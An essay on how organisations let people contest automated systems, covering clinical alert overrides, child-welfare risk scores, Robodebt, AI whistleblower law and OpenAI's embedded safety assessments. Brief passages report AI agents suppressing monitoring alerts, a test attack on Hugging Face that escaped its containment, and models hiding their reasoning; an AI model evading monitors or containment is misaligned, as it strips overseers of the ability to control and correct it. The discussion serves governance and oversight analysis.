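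A menu of override reasons can hide a fault in an alert even when people use the menu properly. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 firings, and in 650 of those overrides they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These reasons describe plans for the patient, so the alert's owner can't learn from them whether the alert was right. The 98 written comments were more useful. Some doctors wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, and others wrote that they disagreed with the recommendation or that another doctor was responsible.

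An override can also point to a problem outside the software. Nurses sometimes override a medicine cabinet to take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (2025), a review of research on these cabinets, lists queues and unclear procedures among the causes. Changing the cabinet's rules would not shorten the queues. One proposal in the review is to ask the nurse for the clinical reason before the cabinet opens, so that the administrator can see what needs fixing.

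### Cranky comments

Some of the best evidence that written reasons for overriding alerts can reveal faulty rules comes from *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy, Ray and colleagues, 2019). The researchers examined all 120 alert rules in a hospital database that had at least ten override comments each. After reading a sample of the comments, they judged 62 rules broken, 13 working but in need of improvement, and 45 fine. They calculated that the comments had revealed faults in at least 26% of all active rules.

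They then tested whether three automatic ways of ranking the 120 rules could help a hospital find the broken ones without reading them all. A set of 20 rules picked at random would include about 10 broken ones.

| How the rules were ranked | Broken rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Number of comments | 8 |
| Words that annoyed people use | 16 |
| A simple statistical classifier trained on sample comments | 17 |

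Counting comments was no better than chance, perhaps because people also write routine explanations when a good alert fires often. So the invented hospital's analyst, who receives a monthly count of dismissals, would learn little more from a count of comments. Searching the comments for a list of irritated words worked almost as well as the classifier, and a hospital with no data scientists could do this.

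The researchers judged which rules were broken by reading the same kind of comments they were testing, so the study shows more clearly that a word list can stand in for a careful reader than that the reader was right. It also leaves out any rule with fewer than ten comments, and a rule whose fault affects only a few dialysis patients might never get that many.

More recent work suggests that such faults are still common. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives several examples. One alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because the patient's long-term problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, although the reason for the current admission would have been a better guide. The invented alert had the same fault with creatinine, because it treated a lasting feature of the patient as new. Another alert, meant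 for doctors admitting patients to hospital, went off by accident when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

### Letting clinicians change the rules

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had clinicians help to change its alerts. McCoy, Russo, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe the programme, Clickbusters, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*. Participants learned a ten-step method and competed to improve alerts in two three-month rounds. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023) summarises the steps as reviewing data and medical evidence on an alert, finding possible improvements, discussing them with the people affected, making and testing the change in a copy of the system, and then evaluating it.

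Vanderbilt had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. After the two rounds, participants had reviewed 84 of the alerts and weekly firings had fallen by about 15%. There was no comparison group, and the drop is an improvement only if the lost firings were unnecessary. The figure doesn't show whether patients did better. Still, the result is good evidence that clinicians' objections to alerts can lead to software changes within months.

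Vanderbilt also has more than 80 physicians trained and certified to build and maintain alerts. A doctor who notices a fault may therefore be able to correct it or know a colleague who can. This removes much of the handing over of problems that failed in the invented hospital, and makes tracing easier because the same person can understand the alert and answer for it. However, these builders are physicians, and the person who understood the dialysis problem was a nurse.

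Reading thousands of comments takes time, so Vanderbilt researchers have tried using language models instead. In the 2024 study of override comments, two physicians and GPT-4 separately summarised the comments on eight alerts, and five experts rated the summaries. GPT-4 wrote five of the eight highest-rated summaries. In the 2023 study, clinicians rated suggestions for improving seven alerts, and ChatGPT wrote 9 of the 20 they rated highest. The clinicians found ChatGPT's suggestions relevant and easy to understand, but accepted few of them without changes.

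These were small tests with few raters, and both models are now old. Summarising itself carries a larger risk. If 400 people complain that an alert is annoying and one kidney nurse explains why it is dangerous for dialysis patients, a good summary of what most people wrote could leave out the nurse's comment. An analyst would do better to ask the model for every distinct medical reason, however rare, along with the original comment.

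### Switching off a sepsis alert

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital stopped using a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a medical records software company. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that COVID-19 had filled the hospital with patients who had fevers but not the bacterial infections that usually cause sepsis, and the alert kept firing on them. The committee that already oversaw the hospital's clinical AI took the alert out of use.

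The same model also misfired elsewhere. Wong, Cao, Lyons and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts rose by 43% in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients arrived, although the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled, a sudden change that anyone watching a simple count would have seen. The invented alert, however, has been wrong about dialysis patients since the day it was installed, so its counts look normal every month. A permanent fault like this usually comes to light only when somebody explains it.

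Michigan could stop the alert with limited loss because its staff were already looking for sepsis. Another study of the model at Michigan, by Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), used records from before the pandemic. The alert missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 7% of sepsis patients were both flagged by the alert and not given antibiotics in time by clinicians. Losing the alert for that 7% mattered, but the loss was much smaller than "switching off the sepsis alert" suggests. The committee made its decision before these results came out. Measuring what an alert adds to ordinary care before any crisis would make it easier for a committee to decide during one.

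### Screeners who could refuse a score but not correct it

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk to the child, based on county records. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

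*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault miscalculated some of the data behind the scores, so screeners sometimes saw a wrong one. The researchers worked out the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the software when the score they saw was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Screeners couldn't see the correct score, so they must have been relying on other information, such as the call itself and the family's history.

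Overrides also changed outcomes across a county. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 points if the county had followed the software alone. The screeners' effect on accuracy was harder to judge, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that they were right each time they disagreed with the software.

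Screeners had much less influence over the software. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), based on observations and interviews, reports that they knew little about how the software reached its scores and felt pressure from the organisation not to override it too often. They also disagreed with its purpose. It predicted whether a child would be removed from home over the next two years, while they were trying to judge whether the child was safe now. Correcting individual scores would not settle that disagreement, because the county would have to change what the software predicts.

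The county replaced its original model with a second version in late 2018. This shows that its developers could change the software, but not that a screener's objection could lead to a change. While the first model was showing wrong scores, the screeners' overrides contained a clue, since a data fault would tend to produce clusters of overrides in cases with similar records. An agency that sees overrides as disobedience will probably not look for such clusters, and one that pushes staff to override less will have fewer to find.

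### Why good overrides aren't enough

Overriding a faulty alert case by case still leaves some patients at risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose the hospital's alert fires wrongly on three dialysis patients a week, or 156 a year, and nurses withhold the fluid nine times out of ten. About 16 patients a year would still get fluid that could harm them. Better training that raised the nurses' success rate to 95% would cut this to about 8. If the overrides led the analyst to correct the rule after four weeks, the alert would fire wrongly only 12 times, and about one patient would get the fluid.

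The correction also protects patients whose nurse is new or tired, or has never worked with dialysis. Training has to reach each of these nurses separately and be repeated every year. Without the correction, the nurses' reasons affect what happens to patients but don't change the alert, which works the same way for the hundredth dialysis patient as for the first.

An analyst has to read the reasons for overrides, check them against what happened to the patients, decide whether to change the rule and tell the nurse the result. Software that learned directly from overrides would adjust to them whether or not there was a good reason for them. If doctors dismiss nine alerts in ten, often within five seconds, a system that learned from their clicks would soon stop warning them about almost anything, including emergencies. The people who clicked most would also have the most influence over it.

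## Whistleblower routes: when internal channels fail

An analyst can correct a rule only if his superiors let him. Suppose the medical director of the invented hospital hears the nurse out but refuses to change the alert because the supplier would charge for the work, and his board supports him. Everyone with power over the alert has now refused, but the nurse can still take her case to a regulator, a court, a journalist or the public, and hope that one of them forces or embarrasses the hospital into changing it.

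### What an outside report needs

An outside body can usually force a change only if the organisation is breaking a rule, the report reaches someone who enforces that rule, and the enforcer can order the organisation to act. The nurse may have trouble meeting each of these conditions. The hospital is following its own protocol, and there may be no law that requires a score to suit dialysis patients. The medical device regulator may not count the software as a device. A journalist doesn't need a legal breach, but can't order a change and will probably want a case in which a patient was harmed, and the nurses have mostly prevented such harm.

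In Australia, people inside and outside the government objected to an automated system called Robodebt for years before a court case helped to end it. Robodebt looked for people who had claimed too much in welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had declared. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the government would demand money from her for fortnights when she had truthfully declared no income and drawn benefits.

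The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recounts that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the head of her department in early 2017 that the scheme was wrong. The scheme continued for more than two years. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaged income alone, and conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was invalid. Unlike Taylor, who had raised her concerns by email, Amato could challenge an unlawful demand in a court with the power to set it aside. But she didn't need an insider to tell her about the system, because she had received one of its notices.

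Outsiders rarely get such a notice about an AI model that a company is still training. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that serious risks could emerge long before a model is released, when only staff can see them.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the directive to breaches of that Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation since 2 August 2026. Before then, they had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless the breach also fell under another law, such as one on product safety or privacy.

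The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, so they keep their protection if they make an honest mistake. They may go straight to the authorities without telling their employer first. The directive protects going public mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time, when there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or when reporting to the authorities would be risky or pointless. An employer who dismisses someone after a report has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. Each member state puts these rules into its own law, and artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some may be late.

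The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, runs an online whistleblowing tool. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to those developers, who can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office must tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it is doing about the report. Anyone else can use a separate form, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. A nurse who objected to an ordinary hospital alert would probably have to go to a national authority instead.

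The promise of an answer helps, but the main weakness is what counts as a breach. The Act's text, as the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces it, does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An engineer who sees an unreleased model misbehave in the company's own test environment may therefore have no breach to report. Lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applies to a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where the test went beyond the environment meant to contain it.

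### California and the other states

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has barred developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that the developer has broken the Act. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by evading its developer's control.

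The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A data engineer who found evidence of such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly concerns breaches of the law. Transformer notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose.

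Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reported every month on the investigation and any action taken, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. A manager can therefore no longer lawfully stop a concern from going further, although he may still influence how the company describes it to the directors.

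SB 53 also makes legal breaches easier to identify, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who knows that the company has ignored its framework can therefore report a violation of state law. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

The attorney general can ask for much more under older laws. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks court orders as well as money. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta wants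 a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has found.

If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which no employee's report could do by itself. There is no sign that an employee's report started the case. Bonta cited OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

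New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but they protect whistleblowers mainly through general employment law. New York's employment law covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that an activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois added a similar ground for protection in 2025. Neither state's employment law limits protection to safety staff or sets a threshold of 50 casualties, so a nurse who reports a dangerous alert is better protected there than under SB 53.

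### Federal law and pre-emption

At the end of 2025, no federal law specifically protected AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May with bipartisan support, but Congress had not passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems or a failure to deal with serious dangers to the public, and would bar employers from making them waive that protection. Other federal laws may help in particular cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public. A safety engineer could use that protection only if the company had misled its investors.

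Federal legislation could also weaken state laws. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting. It would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluations. An employee in California could then no longer report a company for breaching its duty to publish and follow a safety framework, because that duty would no longer exist. Wiblin adds that only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to halt training, that only one court in Washington could grant it, and that each order would lapse after 45 days.

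Wiblin, who campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, concedes that Anthropic had some reason to fear giving the Trump administration wide discretion. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section on state laws. Wiblin says the changes it had offered would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt a model themselves.

### What the companies' own policies add

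OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a row over agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish a whistleblowing policy too. Anthropic already had a reporting process in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the table shows that process as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite. The OpenAI details come from the summary OpenAI (2026) published in January.

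| | SB 53 minimum for large developers | OpenAI | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | AI safety, breaches of law or of company policy | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives it | The company decides, but officers and directors must see it | Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams, and for some issues the board's Audit Committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the report concerns that officer |
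| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, through a line open at all hours | Yes |

OpenAI's whistleblowing policy has the widest scope, since a researcher can report a model they think is unsafe without showing that anyone has broken a rule. But the lawyers who handle reports would also defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit, which Transformer calls a major conflict of interest. These lawyers have a reason to investigate thoroughly, because an ignored warning looks terrible in court, but also a reason to avoid putting their findings in writing.

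Anthropic avoided this by naming one responsible officer and providing a way to bypass him and reach the board. From October 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He was well placed to understand a technical concern, but he also had a large stake in the models it might delay.

### Who reports, and what happens to them

The largest study of internal reports uses more than a million records from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that firms with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. In a 2018 article on the work, they estimated that a markedly higher volume of reports (one standard deviation) went with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. Managers may have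 fixed problems before anyone sued, or better-run firms may both receive more reports and do less wrong, as may have been true of Edmondson's hospital units.

Employees often expose problems that their organisation fails to fix. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traces how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%) or the auditors (10%). In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

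The same study found that 82% of the employees it identified by name had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. People who remain anonymous presumably do better, so this figure overstates the risk to an average whistleblower. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2021), 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Such a large jump in a few years suggests that the answers depend partly on the questions or on who responded, but even 44% is high enough to make a careful person hesitate to report.

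Fraud is also easier to report than a faulty AI system. It breaks a known law and leaves records that an investigator can check, whereas a researcher who thinks a model is learning to hide its reasoning may have to explain the evidence before anyone can judge it.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

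Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the organisation that investigated the attack. In posts reprinted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says managers told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI later said the researchers' statements left out a further breach of trust, but did not describe the breach.

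Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and three people in the same investigation could have broken the same rule, but the company's account is too vague to check.

SB 53 would probably protect only part of what the researchers did. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR is none of these, so even an employee who told METR about a catastrophic risk would have no protection under that section. Korbak also says he had warned colleagues for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. If those warnings met the Act's threshold and he could show they contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

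Colleagues may draw their own conclusions about a dismissal before a court rules on it. Suppose ten engineers know about a hazard that management ignores, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it outside the company. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40%. If an unexplained dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone reports falls to about 10%. This would happen even if OpenAI had good cause for the dismissal, because the engineers can't see that cause. The three researchers warned of such an effect in a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

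### Assessors inside the company

After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations to take part. An embedded assessor could be a good person for an employee to tell about a concern, since assessors understand the technology, work on site and don't report to the employee's manager.

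*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's terms with OpenAI make it difficult for employees to report concerns to Apollo in confidence. Suppose an engineer knows that someone switched off a monitor during a training run, and she approaches Apollo. If OpenAI has not approved her in advance as a contact, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so she loses her confidentiality before she can explain what happened.

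If she is an approved contact, Apollo can listen to her, but its terms, which thezvi quotes, allow it to publish what she says only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is useful because a refusal would itself attract attention. But if only three people knew about the monitor, asking OpenAI to confirm the story could reveal the source.

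Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet approved, that no standards for this work exist, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Requiring confirmation is also partly justified, because an assessor who published a rumour could damage the company and mislead the public.

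Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week assessment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This gives the committee, which depends on the company for information, a second source, but only on matters related to the assessment.

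Employees' knowledge matters especially because assessors can read very little of the material themselves. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. An employee who already knows which run went wrong could save such a team days of searching.

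### Letters and a resignation

Staff who don't have a legal breach to report, or don't trust the people who would receive their report, can appeal to the public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter that became known as "Right to Warn". According to TechRepublic, they asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators and independent organisations, to support open criticism, and to end retaliation. The current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

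Departing OpenAI staff had apparently risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he gave up equity to be free to criticise it. Altman had promised to change the agreements about two weeks before the letter, and OpenAI's anonymous line had opened in April, so neither can be credited to the letter. OpenAI published its policy four months after the letter, and the following year California required large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. However, that channel leads to the company itself, and the signers had also wanted one that led to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

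The pressure was greater in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. A New York Times report, reprinted by The Irish Times, describes staff at several companies urging executives to pause development, and others beginning to voice their fears under their own names. A petition asking the US government to pace AI development drew 1,386 signatures. Wang, a signer, guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading laboratories, which would put their total workforce at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The share who agreed could be higher, because signing carries a risk, but the petition doesn't show what those who didn't sign think.

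Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and others agreed. Altman made his pledge on evaluators the same day. The timing suggests that the staff had some influence, but the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed executives, politicians and staff, and might have led to the same statements without Coxon. The pledge was much weaker by the time it took effect. OpenAI's November rules gave its assessors much less access than an employee has, as Transluce itself says.

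Wiblin thinks companies respond to such pressure because they fear losing people they can't easily replace. One earlier episode supports him, though the pressure there did not favour caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation, and he came back within days. Staff can evidently overturn a decision at the top when almost all of them want to, but this one came from the body responsible for overseeing the company.

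Resigning also has a downside for the person's former colleagues. Coxon can speak freely now, but he can no longer see what Anthropic is training. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, suggested that those who remained ask how to use their leverage.

### Secrets, mistakes and trust

Companies object that outside reports can reveal trade secrets. OpenAI, citing national security, prohibits current and former employees from revealing them except where the law protects the disclosure. The concern is reasonable, since a leaked training method could help a competitor or a hostile government, and the leak cannot be undone. But telling a regulator in confidence is very different from publishing. Under US law, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report a suspected breach of the law, is immune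 from liability under trade-secret law. The EU directive similarly treats a protected report as lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

Neither rule helps someone whose concern involves no breach. A researcher who thinks a lawful training run is dangerous, and can't prove it without describing the method, has to choose between silence and the risk of a lawsuit. A regulator authorised to receive confidential reports about dangers, lawful or not, would solve much of this problem if it had staff who could understand the reports.

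Some reports will be wrong, and a mistaken one can put a company through months of investigation. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because the more employees can each report alone, the more likely it is that one of them will make a mistaken report. The problem is much worse for public disclosure than for confidential reports, since a regulator can look into a mistaken report and drop it before anyone else acts. EU rules reflect this difference by protecting reports to the authorities more readily than announcements to the press.

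The objection about trust is harder to answer. Managers who expect leaks may tell fewer people about a problem. If only five people in a company know that an agent has escaped, most of those who might have noticed an inadequate response don't know about the problem. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. A company that becomes more secretive may also push people towards the press, because they no longer expect its own procedures to work.

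Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, argues that companies would benefit from a good internal reporting system because staff who know about it may use it before they go to regulators or reporters. He wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not agreed to do this by late 2025. A year without reports would be as ambiguous as an unused veto, but employees could at least see whether anyone had used the system and whether anything had changed as a result.

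## Does a working channel make the whole system responsive to reasons?

Suppose the invented hospital builds channels that work. The kidney nurse's reason reaches the medical director, he weighs it, and the analyst corrects the score. The same would happen with a good reason from anyone else on the staff. One could still doubt whether the hospital itself responds to reasons or merely employs people who do. The argument for the hospital is short:

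1. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people.
2. An organisation's members are relevant people, and their good reasons for changing an automated system are relevant reasons.
3. Working channels make the automated system's behaviour vary with those reasons.
4. So the organisation and the automated system together meet the tracking condition.

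The alert cannot recognise reasons, but the system it belongs to may still respond to them. In *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) consider the worry that machines may not be intelligent enough to recognise reasons and the conflicts between them. They answer that the system includes people, rules and infrastructure as well as the device, so the people can supply the responsiveness. On this definition, the nurse and the director are parts of the system. They also treat tracking as a matter of degree, which suits organisations better than a pass-or-fail test would.

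### Responding to the reason or to the person

An organisation may change its software because someone important complained, whatever the complaint was. Compare a hospital that responds to reasons with one that responds only to rank:

| Who objects to the alert | Is the objection right? | Hospital that responds to reasons | Hospital that responds to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Changes it | Leaves it |
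| Nurse | No | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Chief surgeon | Yes | Changes it | Changes it |
| Chief surgeon | No | Leaves it | Changes it |

The two hospitals behave identically when the chief surgeon is right, so a success with a senior person behind it is no evidence that the system responds to reasons. Cases where a junior person has a good reason or a senior person has a bad one are much more informative.

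Veluwenkamp (2022) makes the objection more exact by distinguishing motivating reasons, for which people act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain has a motivating reason, but no normative reason if the day stays dry. People can also get the facts right but misjudge which actions they support. A nurse could be wrong about a patient's kidneys, or right about them but wrong that fluid would do harm.

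Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind it do. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason, since she wants a high and believes the drug will bring one, but she lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons for stopping. By the same logic, changing software whenever enough members want it changed doesn't by itself make an organisation responsive to good reasons.

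The definition of a working channel partly answers this question, because it requires the system to change for sufficient reasons and to stay the same otherwise. But an organisation learns the facts only through its members' beliefs, which somebody has to check. With stop-work authority, the check comes after the work stops. The cook's reasonable belief about the sling is enough to stop the lift, and whether it resumes depends on the facts.

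Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that it is sometimes wrong for a system to track only normative reasons. A gambling addict might tell his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. Similarly, if a patient refuses fluid for a poor reason, staff should usually still withhold it. Veluwenkamp could reply that the refusal itself counts against giving the fluid. That reply works for choices that belong to one person, but a nurse's wish to be rid of the alert doesn't count in the same way, because the alert also protects other people.

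### Whose reasons count

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. For a car, the most proximal reasons are simple intentions, such as to brake now. The driver's plan to get home is more distal, and laws and social norms are more distal still. Each type of reason typically belongs to particular agents, from the driver for the most proximal to the government for the most distal.

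Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the ordering with a sample policy. The car follows the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Lucy, who distrusts her autopilot, drives home by hand through fog. The car lets her until it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because her plan to get home safely outranks her intention to drive straight on. John sees the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue outranks his plan to go home. They stress that other policies are possible and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

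This policy supports the nurse's decision to withhold the fluid. The director's protocol is more distal than her intention and would otherwise take priority, but the protocol's own purpose is more distal still, and withholding the fluid serves that purpose. The policy ranks reasons rather than people, and the person closest to the behaviour may be the only one who can see that a distal reason is at stake. The sailor who halts a launch is in the same position, since he acts for a purpose that the captain shares.

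Distance doesn't help when members share a purpose but disagree about how to serve it. A kidney doctor and an intensive-care doctor may both want to help patients who are getting worse. The kidney doctor may want the alert to fire less often on dialysis patients, while the intensive-care doctor wants to keep it sensitive because it sometimes catches a real emergency.

The premise about relevant people has a larger gap, because it mentions only members. The patients who receive the fluid aren't members, and neither were the Australians who received Robodebt notices. John's car, by contrast, responds to the crash victims, who have no part in owning or running it. A defender of the argument can say that members pass on outsiders' reasons, as the nurse does for her patients, and that channels such as Martha's Rule admit outsiders directly. Baum and colleagues want the people an AI agent affects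 to have some input when its user reviews what it did, and they want the rules the agent works under to be open to challenge.

This reply works only where somebody sees the people affected. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that if people become eligible for rescue only when a rescue system can see them, the response will stop covering needs that are hard to measure. Nobody inside the organisation would raise such a need, because nobody there would know of it. The argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that channels make a system respond to members' reasons, and to outsiders' reasons only as far as someone can get them into a channel.

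### When the reasons don't settle the matter

After hearing both doctors, the director may find that neither has the better case. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. There can be good reasons for each without either being better. The two aren't exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary in law ought to decide the matter, and for most people it wouldn't.

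If the reasons permit either of two settings for the alert, the kidney doctor's reason is good but not sufficient, and the alert may properly stay as it is even when the channel works. An outsider who sees ten good objections and no change can't tell whether the channel is broken or whether each objection wasn't sufficient to require a change.

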